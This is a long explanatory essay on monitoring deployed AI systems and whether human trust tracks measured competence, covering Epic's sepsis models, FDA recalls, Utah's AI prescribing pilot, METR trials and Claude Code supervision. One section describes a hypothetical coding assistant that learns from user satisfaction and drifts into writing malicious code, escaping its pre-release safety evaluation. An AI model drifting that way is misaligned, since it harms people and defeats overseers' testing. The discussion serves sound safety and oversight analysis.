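The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap in accuracy to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, which doesn't help those doctors. This was a failure of construct validity, and nothing in the study suggests that the model had got worse since its release.

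Epic's figures were too high for some models but not all. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models. The sepsis model averaged 0.65, and two others also scored below the range Epic had reported. But a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate averaged 0.79, almost exactly as Epic had reported.

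Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It addressed several of the criticisms, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 stays in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it outperformed the old version in all four systems.

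Even so, the four health systems would have had very different results with it. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. The share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% to 26%. A hospital that copied another's threshold could easily have had far too many alerts or far too few.

### Drift in patients, practice and equipment

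A model that suits a hospital today may not suit it in two years, because the patients may be older or have a new variant of a disease. Updated treatment guidelines can change what a test result implies about a patient's future, and new laboratory instruments can shift the results, as *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* points out. In pathology, a scanner upgrade or a new way of staining tissue can change how every image looks, according to *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*.

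Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. One system predicted which ward patients would need intensive care within a day. Its AUROC was 0.82 before release, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that.

The model's calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, worsened much sooner. The calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71, while the intercept, which should be 0, went from about 0 to −0.36. If 0.71 and −0.36 describe the same fitted line, patients to whom the model gave an 80% risk had an actual risk of about 65%. A model like this still ranks patients fairly well, but a ward that raises an alert at a fixed level of risk will get the wrong number of alerts.

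Worse calibration was far more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients' demographics. For example, laboratory results were more often still pending when the model made its prediction. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, whereas the diagnoses predicted by one of the four systems took two to eight weeks to confirm. Tracking a quicker outcome can also give an early warning. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking a model of 30-day survival against 5-day survival.

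Kopanitsa's study covers four anonymous systems in one organisation and excludes any that staff had retrained or adjusted. Its findings therefore describe unmaintained models, and well-maintained ones may do better. The study also can't show that the missing inputs caused the decline.

### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

Some of a model's apparent decline may even result from its success, because staff who act on its alerts can prevent the outcomes it predicted. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care. A model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100, so it catches 80% of cases and 53% of its alerts are correct. Staff treat everyone it flags and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations. The records now contain only 40 deteriorations, 20 of them in flagged patients. The model therefore appears to catch only 50% of cases, with 13% of its alerts correct,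 and it would appear to catch none if staff had prevented all 80.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that hospitals could abandon good models for this reason. They propose estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, (20 + 60)/150 restores the true 53%. Their method recovered the right figures in simulations, but with real patients it depends on an estimate of how well the treatment works. That estimate assumes no hidden differences between treated and untreated patients, which nobody can fully check.

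A hospital could avoid the problem by withholding the model's warnings for a random tenth of patients and measuring its performance on those patients. In the example, this would allow about six preventable deteriorations per 1,000 patients. Ansari and colleagues consider withholding warnings ethically difficult once clinicians depend on them.

The effect may explain part of Kopanitsa's results. Two of the four systems prompted staff to act, and those two came to overestimate risk the most. This would happen if staff had prevented some of the predicted outcomes, but missing inputs could produce the same pattern.

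Acting on warnings can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which can cause a doubtful case to be recorded as sepsis and the alert to be counted as correct. Recorded sepsis rates didn't change noticeably when the new version arrived, so it probably added little bias of this kind. But the old version also raised alerts, so a bias shared by both versions wouldn't show up in this comparison.

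If AI replaces the expert, there may be no expert judgment to compare its output with. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers systems that would clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find reading errors by comparing radiologists' reports, but these X-rays would have no such reports. The article suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI clears.

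### The FDA's approvals and what comes after them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises most AI medical devices through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The route doesn't require a trial in patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. Only about half had any published details of a study, and six had a randomised trial. The median sample size, where published, was 300.

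Published follow-up on cleared AI medical devices is rare. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices and peer-reviewed publications for 12. Only three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's clearance summaries, which would miss many that hospitals ran later. The FDA also receives safety information that it doesn't publish.

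Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the kind of device may explain some of it, since devices that include hardware had a much higher recall rate than pure software. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no problem reports in either of the public databases the researchers searched, so a hospital that relied on those databases would have had no warning about them.

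A significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new application. A law passed in December 2022 lets developers submit a predetermined change control plan instead. According to the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

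The developer of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it on each hospital's records, and promise to release a retrained version only if its AUROC on recent patients is at least 0.80. The FDA would approve this test in advance, and the developer would apply it to each retrained version. Such a plan covers only changes to the model that the developer foresaw. It doesn't help if the hospital changes and nobody retrains the model.

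In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures to track, where the data should come from and what should trigger a response. The request created no new duties.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A state-approved pilot in Utah reduces human review in stages. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

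By the rule of three, if the system makes no errors with the first 100 patients, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3%. If it makes none with the first 500, that limit falls to about 0.6%. At an error rate of 3%, the system would make about 12 mistakes with the next 400 patients, and physicians would find them only after the prescriptions had gone out. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

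A single mistake raises these limits to about 4.7% after 100 patients and 0.9% after 500. The limits also hold only if reviewers notice every error. If physicians catch four in five, a clean record rules out only error rates above about 3.7% after 100 patients and 0.75% after 500. Some errors may not be visible at review, such as one that causes a bad reaction weeks later.

The limits on the error rate are much weaker for particular groups of patients. If ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin, on which acne can look different, making no errors on those ten rules out only error rates above 26%.

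The weekly sample has to detect any later decline. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week. If the error rate rises to 5%, they have a 64% chance of seeing a mistake in the first week. If it rises to 1%, the chance is 18%, and the first mistake takes five or six weeks to appear on average.

The short list of permitted drugs probably protects patients from rare errors more than the review does. The AI can prescribe only certain treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the damage a mistake can do. An error rate as high as 0.6% may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be alarming for insulin.

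### NIST's survey and the EU's monitoring duty

Outside medicine, few organisations have settled methods for monitoring AI. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by NIST as AI 800-4, set out to learn what stands in the way. They held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

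| Category | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | Whether its outputs are good and people can understand it |
| Security | Whether it resists attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and other rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it does people good more widely |

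Some obstacles apply to all six. There are no widely trusted standards for monitoring methods, and a measure that suits one use often doesn't suit another. Monitoring is expensive and needs experts who are hard to hire. It can also intrude on users' privacy, and rules that protect privacy can limit it. At Anthropic, such rules limited which conversations engineers could read to trace bugs. Companies have little reason to share reports of their own failures. One participant said it was unclear what an organisation should do after finding an anomaly.

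The main difficulties in monitoring functionality, the category closest to competence, are setting a baseline, detecting drift and finding correct answers to score against. NIST lists how often to monitor as one of the open questions. This evidence records what experts find difficult, so it can't show how often monitoring fails or which obstacle does the most harm.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor the systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI in many medical devices and AI that screens job applicants. Under Article 72, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and must check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The effort must be in proportion to the risk. Other articles require providers to report serious incidents and organisations that use the system to monitor how it works. Article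 72 sets no minimum performance and no testing interval, so a provider could comply with a plan too weak to detect a moderate decline.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2026 as the date the duty starts for high-risk systems. The original Act set that date but gave AI in products such as medical devices until August 2027. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed postponing these dates to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in products. On either timetable, the duty does not yet apply to medical devices.

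### Systems that keep learning in use

The methods described so far assume that a system stays the same between updates. Today's language models mostly do, because developers fix their parameters after training and before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models whose parameters would change as people use them. Such changes are harder to undo than a chatbot's stored notes about earlier conversations, which anyone can delete, because nobody knows how to reliably remove one learned habit from a model's parameters.

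The article describes a hypothetical programming assistant that refuses to write malicious code. Users sometimes object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies users, it may gradually refuse less, even without an attack or deliberate update. The results of a pre-release test would then no longer describe the model in use.

One proposed remedy is to limit how far the model may move from the tested version and retest it when it reaches that limit. The limit is hard to choose because a small change in the parameters can matter much more than a large one. Other proposals are to log every update, keep the parts that control safe behaviour fixed, or give regulators continuous access. None of these remedies is ready for use.

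A developer could also test every update before it takes effect, much as under an FDA change plan. Suppose the test stops 95% of harmful updates. If 20 harmful updates come up in a year, there is still a 64% chance that at least one gets through, so the developer would need a way to restore an earlier version quickly. If each customer's copy learns separately, there is less evidence about any one copy. Epic's second sepsis model has a mild form of this problem because each hospital adjusts its own copy.

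### One-off tests and monitoring compared

| | One-off test | Continued monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Tasks and scoring stay fixed | Users, staff and equipment change along with the results |
| Realism | Only situations the testers included | Real cases, including ones nobody expected |
| Timing | Before anyone relies on the system | After people are using it, and later still if outcomes are slow |
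| Correct answers | Experts can agree on them beforehand | Often late, missing or altered by the system's own use |
| Cost | Mostly paid once | Continues as long as the system is in use |
| Privacy | Can use invented cases or data given with consent | Usually needs records about real people |
| People exposed | None, if the cases are old or invented | Everyone the system serves |
| Access to data | Open to outsiders if the test is public | Often only the developer and the organisation using the system |

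In silent running, the model scores real patients, but staff don't see the results until the trial is over. Nobody depends on the model during the trial, and its warnings can't change the outcomes. Silent running still costs money and needs patients' data, and it doesn't show how staff would respond to the alerts.

A silent trial of Epic's first sepsis model could have taken about two weeks, the time needed to see about 100 cases of sepsis at Michigan's rate of admissions. With that many cases, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.63 is about 0.06, small enough to distinguish it from 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range.

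The retailer can do the same with its refund agent. For a few weeks, the agent decides every request but issues no refunds, and employees handle the same requests without seeing its decisions. The retailer then examines the cases where they disagree to see which decision was right, since the employees will sometimes be wrong.

### Whether monitoring excuses weak testing

AI systems need monitoring after release because no earlier test can include next year's patients, equipment or habits. Kopanitsa's four systems all passed their tests and later got worse. Monitoring can also find rare faults that trials miss. A study of 300 patients has a 97% chance of missing a fault that affects one patient in 10,000, and a trial large enough to find it might keep a useful device from patients for years. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that oversight of aircraft and drugs continues after approval,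 with compulsory accident reports for aircraft and surveillance of side effects for drugs. AI has much less of this. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, cite a review which found that only 5% of evaluations of AI agents examined behaviour over time.

Critics reply that a promise to monitor lets developers release products they have barely tested. Patients then bear the risk of being test subjects, often without knowing it, and hospitals pay to find faults the developer could have found. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that developers gain more from reaching the market quickly than from running trials, and the higher recall rate among devices without clinical studies fits their argument.

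The promised monitoring may also be poor. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring of AI in radiology as often manual and improvised, relying on informal feedback and reports of harm. Even good evidence may not lead anyone to act. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model, according to Epic's figures in Wong and colleagues' paper.

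The critics are right that developers should find common faults before release. If a fault affects 5% of patients, a study of 300 is almost certain to include someone affected. Regulators could reasonably require such a study, or a silent trial, before they count a monitoring plan in a device's favour. Monitoring would then be for rare faults and later changes, which no affordable test could have found. It also needs a rule, agreed before release, for when to switch the system off. Without one, a hospital that has built its routines around a model has a strong reason to keep using it and wait for more data.

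## Whether people's trust follows measured competence

Good measurements of an AI system are useful only if the people who decide how to use it take them into account. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people who relied on older machines too much or too little. Pilots trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automatic navigation failed, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost some of the benefit of having them.

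### Matching trust to ability

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, which is much the same as being well-grounded. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to neglect it.

A manager's trust needs resolution as well as calibration, meaning it should differ clearly between good and bad systems. A manager who rates a 60%-accurate agent at 80% and a 95%-accurate agent at 85% ranks them correctly but hardly distinguishes them. Trust should also be specific to the task and the time. If the refund agent gets 98% of returns right but only 78% of exchanges, a manager who is 90% confident in both is about right on average, but too low for returns and too high for exchanges. The same manager may still be 90% confident months after an update has made the agent worse.

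Task-specific trust may be especially hard to achieve with language models. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan on how people generalise from one ability to another. We expect a friend who is fussy about grammar to write good sentences too, and people form beliefs about language models in a similar way. Such beliefs can easily be wrong about a model that handles shop refunds well but fails most of Sierra's banking tasks.

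Researchers measure trust by asking people to rate it, and reliance by watching what people do. The two can differ, but Baltes and colleagues point out that some studies by companies that sell programming assistants treat a high acceptance rate as trust.

### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether people respond to a published accuracy score. It asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. Some people read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. The model's predictions were the same for everyone. After 20 of the 40 tasks, people learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80%.

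The team measured how often people's final answers matched the model's, but people sometimes had the same answer already. The switch fraction is more informative. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer. The team also asked people to rate their trust from one to ten.

People followed the model more when they had read that its accuracy was 90% or 95%. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% had about the same effect as stating none. Before people received feedback, stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in the switch fraction and 4.9% of the variation in self-reported trust. After the feedback, those figures fell to 1.4% and 0.8%. Paying some people ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

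Two further experiments varied the model's performance in the first half. In one, with 757 new participants, people who had seen the model get everything right still trusted it more when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. There was no detectable difference among those who had seen it get only 55% right. In the last experiment, with 1,042 people, observed accuracy affected trust whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Trust therefore rose with observed accuracy, but it also depended on stated accuracy when the predictions were identical.

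People may have given their own experience too much weight. The stated accuracies came from tests on 500 speed daters, while the feedback covered only 20. If the two groups were alike, someone who had read "95%" and then saw the model get 16 out of 20 right should still have expected an accuracy of about 94%. But a model with 95% accuracy would get 16 or fewer right less than 2% of the time, so this person also had reason to suspect that the stated accuracy didn't apply to the cases they saw.

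People can make more mistakes if they follow a model too rarely. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time, a model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model is right 68% of the time. A person who always switches to the model's answer will be right 80% of the time, while one who switches in half the disagreements will be right only 72.5% of the time.

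*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports a later experiment in which people saw a model's accuracy and its confidence in each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow the model more than its confidence did, especially once they had seen it perform.

### How much one error should count

Yin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed people. In a simulated factory, users' trust settled at a level related to the system's accuracy, but failures affected trust more than successes did.

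A strong reaction to failure can be reasonable. Suppose the retailer's manager thinks the refund agent is either 99% or 90% accurate. Each correct refund multiplies the odds in favour of 99% by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, while each error divides them by ten. One error therefore cancels out about 24 successes. But the manager would be making a mistake to drop the agent if even 90% accuracy is better than the employees' record.

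*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes studies by Patricia Kahr and colleagues in which people made a series of legal decisions with AI advice. Their trust changed over the series and depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation it gave and when its errors occurred. The order of an agent's errors is no guide to its error rate if the agent never changes, but if it may have changed, recent errors deserve more weight than old ones. A strong first impression can mislead people in either case, but a strong reaction to a recent error may be sensible.

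Most experiments last a single session, so they can't show whether trust eventually settles at the right level. Kahr and colleagues studied logistics professionals who worked with an AI planning system over a longer period. They came to trust it even though they recognised its flaws. According to de Jong, their trust depended on the system's performance, transparency and consistency, and on their own values.

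### Confident wording

People who use a chatbot often have no accuracy score or feedback to go by, so they judge an answer partly by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. The study used questions from MMLU and a trivia collection, answered by the now-old models GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Participants saw the model's explanation but not the probability it had assigned to its answer.

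That hidden probability was a much better guide to the right answer than the explanation. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the models assigned a higher probability to the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People believed answers most when the wording was "sure", less when it was "somewhat sure", and least when it was "not sure". They also believed answers more when the explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A supplier could therefore raise trust in its agent by lengthening its explanations.

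People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions may explain part of this. The team included an unusually large share of questions on which the models were uncertain, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only 55% and 50% right, so someone who expected the models' normal accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling which answers were wrong.

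Matching the wording to the model's hidden probability narrowed both gaps. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this by selecting ratings from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the probability, so nobody used an assistant whose wording always matched. Better judgement also didn't lead to better answers on the multiple-choice questions. Participants knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's. A warning helps only if someone can act on it, for example by passing a doubtful refund to an experienced employee.

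Honest wording also requires the model's confidence to be accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average, particularly on hard tasks, though underconfident on the easiest. Even well-calibrated confidence may be a poor guide to individual errors. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but only by also withholding more than half of its correct ones.

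### METR's developer trials

Experienced professionals can also misjudge AI's usefulness in their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and chose 246 real tasks from them. A simulated coin flip usually decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

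Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted that AI would cut the time, economists by 39% and machine-learning specialists by 38%.

The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even at 2%, the programmers' estimate would be wrong by 22 percentage points. They had no easy way to notice the error, because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

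One participant admits in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* to keeping some important or daunting tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI. AI may therefore have helped more with the programmers' work as a whole than with the tasks they submitted. That could explain part of the gap if they were also thinking of their other work when they estimated how much time AI saved them.

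In a different setting, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI tools cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. So the programmers in METR's trial may have been right that AI saves time in much programming, but wrong about code they knew extremely well.

Those results are from older tools. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

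These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours". METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It believes AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

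The second trial also gives some evidence that developers know where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers may therefore be reasonably good at choosing which tasks to give an AI, even when they misjudge how much time it will save.

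METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the 18% time saving in the second trial means working only 1.2 times as fast. Tools had improved since the trial, which had also missed some of the keenest users, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole difference. METR could see public work by two of the seven respondents who reported the most extreme gains, and judged that both had overstated them.

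Respondents also estimated that AI was making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people with different jobs, and the survey question was about value rather than speed. However, METR expects people to report larger gains in speed than in value, so asking about speed would probably have widened the gap between the two results. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

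### How users supervise Claude Code

In real use, the clearest signs of trust are how often people check an agent and how often they stop it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked both in Claude Code. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.)

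The longest uninterrupted turns (one in a thousand) also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* points out that the growth was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, so better models can't be the only reason.

The study describes the gradual shift as a steady accumulation of trust, but it also notes that some users may have taken a while to change Claude Code's default settings, which required approval of every action. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to stay, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

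Interruptions have risen partly because automatic approval has become more common. Users who no longer approve each action individually can't stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have to interrupt.

### Learning or complacency

Users who supervise an agent less may have learned what it does well, or they may have stopped paying attention. Their approval rates can't show which. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. If 99.9% of those requests are harmless, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

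To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That decline is good evidence of complacency, because the command was just as dangerous and only the number of earlier requests had grown. The overall figure may exaggerate the problem in real work. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automatic check.

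Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but they show that people don't approve everything automatically. Most likely, users both learn to concentrate on plans and become careless about routine commands.

The interruption rate alone doesn't show whether a user has learned to recognise an agent's mistakes. Researchers would also need to know which of the agent's actions were wrong. Suppose five turns in every 100 go wrong, and an experienced user interrupts nine. If those nine include four of the five bad turns, the user has learned to recognise mistakes. A user who interrupted nine turns at random would usually catch none of the bad ones.

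Researchers should also follow the same people over time, so that users who leave don't distort the comparison. They could occasionally insert harmless test errors, like Anthropic's false command but in people's normal work, to see whether attention declines over months as well as within a session.

Researchers can also test this with past faults, such as the bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning in sessions left idle. If users of those sessions interrupted the agent more and turned off automatic approval, while other users did not change their behavior, the affected users' trust was following the agent's ability. If the affected users did not change their behavior either, they were probably relying on the agent's reputation.

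### Why use can rise while trust falls

Surveys of developers suggest that use and trust can move in opposite directions. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which favourable views of AI tools fell from 70% to 60%. In that survey, 46% of developers didn't trust the tools' output, and 66% said their top frustration was answers that were "almost right but not quite".

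Use has kept growing. Anthropic reports in a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users now average 20 hours a week using it. The trust figures are older and cover many more products, so they can't show whether trust is still falling.

An untrustworthy tool can still be worth using. Suppose a programmer needs ten minutes to check an AI's code, and correct code saves 40 minutes of writing. Using the AI saves time overall if its code is right more than a quarter of the time, so the programmer could reasonably use it every day while distrusting most of what it produces. This works only if the check catches the errors, which is why almost-right answers are frustrating.

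Average trust can also fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 50 developers use AI and 80% of them trust it. Then 40 more start using it because their employers expect it, and 30% of those trust it. The share of users who trust AI falls from 80% to 58%, even though the number who trust it rises from 40 to 52.

Trust may also be falling because people are learning from experience. Someone who uses a tool for 20 hours a week sees many more of its mistakes than someone who has only read about its benchmark scores. If trust had been too high before, the fall would be an improvement. To test this, a survey would have to ask people how often they expect the tool to be right at a particular task, and compare their answers with its measured success rate. A general question about trust can't show whether people trust the tool too much or too little.

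### Why people rely too much in some settings and too little in others

The experiments, field data and surveys all suggest that people's general impression of an AI system is more accurate than their judgement of individual cases. Yin and colleagues' participants responded to the model's accuracy, but Steyvers and colleagues' participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Claude Code users scrutinise plans but miss dangerous commands.

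The evidence conflicts on whether people rely on AI too much or too little. The testers approved almost anything, but de Jong cites a trial in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model outperformed them.

Effort may explain part of the difference. Claude Code's users can continue immediately if they approve a request, while checking it takes time. A doctor who has already reached a diagnosis has to do extra work to reconsider it. In both cases, people may be choosing the option that takes less effort. If so, requiring the retailer's employees to record their own decision before seeing the agent's would make them rely on it less.

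de Jong describes experiments with methods of this kind, which researchers call cognitive forcing. They reduced over-reliance on average, mostly among people who enjoy thinking hard. But they slow people down, and their effect may wear off as people get used to them.

### Whether publishing scores improves reliance

*Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that there was no conclusive evidence that information about a model's performance helps people use it better, and the evidence is still thin. Yin and colleagues showed that people followed the same predictions more often when the model's stated score was 95% than when it was 60%, so a misleading score would presumably influence people just as much as an accurate one.

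METR's survey is weak evidence that measurements can correct people's beliefs. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that knowing the results made them more realistic, but they may also have overcorrected or done different work from the other groups.

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing how thoroughly a system's performance has been measured, alongside the performance itself. The scheme rates each system from 1 to 4 on performance measurement and on four other subjects, including security and ease of use. An agent that is right 70% of the time can get a high rating for performance measurement if its developers have tested it thoroughly on the user's task. This would help a buyer distinguish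 a 90% accuracy figure backed by thorough testing from a guess. Steinmetz and colleagues applied the scheme to two examples but did not test whether it changes how people rely on a system.

Separate scores for different tasks would probably help more than an overall score, because people can use them to decide what to check. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 600 returns a day with 98% accuracy and 400 exchanges with 78% accuracy, and employees have time to check 400 decisions. If they know only that the agent is right 90% of the time, they can do no better than check at random, and they will find about 40 of the day's 100 errors. If they know both scores, they can check every exchange and find 88.

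## Whether competence is enough to justify trust

Even if the retailer knew exactly how often its agent made mistakes, it would still have to decide whether to trust the agent. When it argues that a 90% score justifies letting the agent issue refunds unsupervised, it assumes that competence is enough. Some philosophers think a good success rate is enough reason to believe a machine's answers. Others think trust also requires something no success rate can supply, such as goodwill or a sense of duty.

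### Believing the results of an opaque process

Nobody can follow every step by which a large language model produces an answer. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque, and they disagree about whether anyone is justified in believing its results. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) discuss this problem for computer simulations, which also have too many steps for a person to check. On their view, called computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true results.

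An example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who developed the general theory, compares two espresso machines. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, but there is less reason to expect another from a bad machine that made a good cup by luck. The drinker doesn't have to know how either machine works.

Goldman's version requires only that the process be reliable. Durán and Formanek also want people to have reasons to believe it is reliable, and they suggest four sources: tests of the program against its mathematics and real observations, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert opinion alone fairly weak. As an example of agreement, they cite two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy that predicted its peak at nearly the same time.

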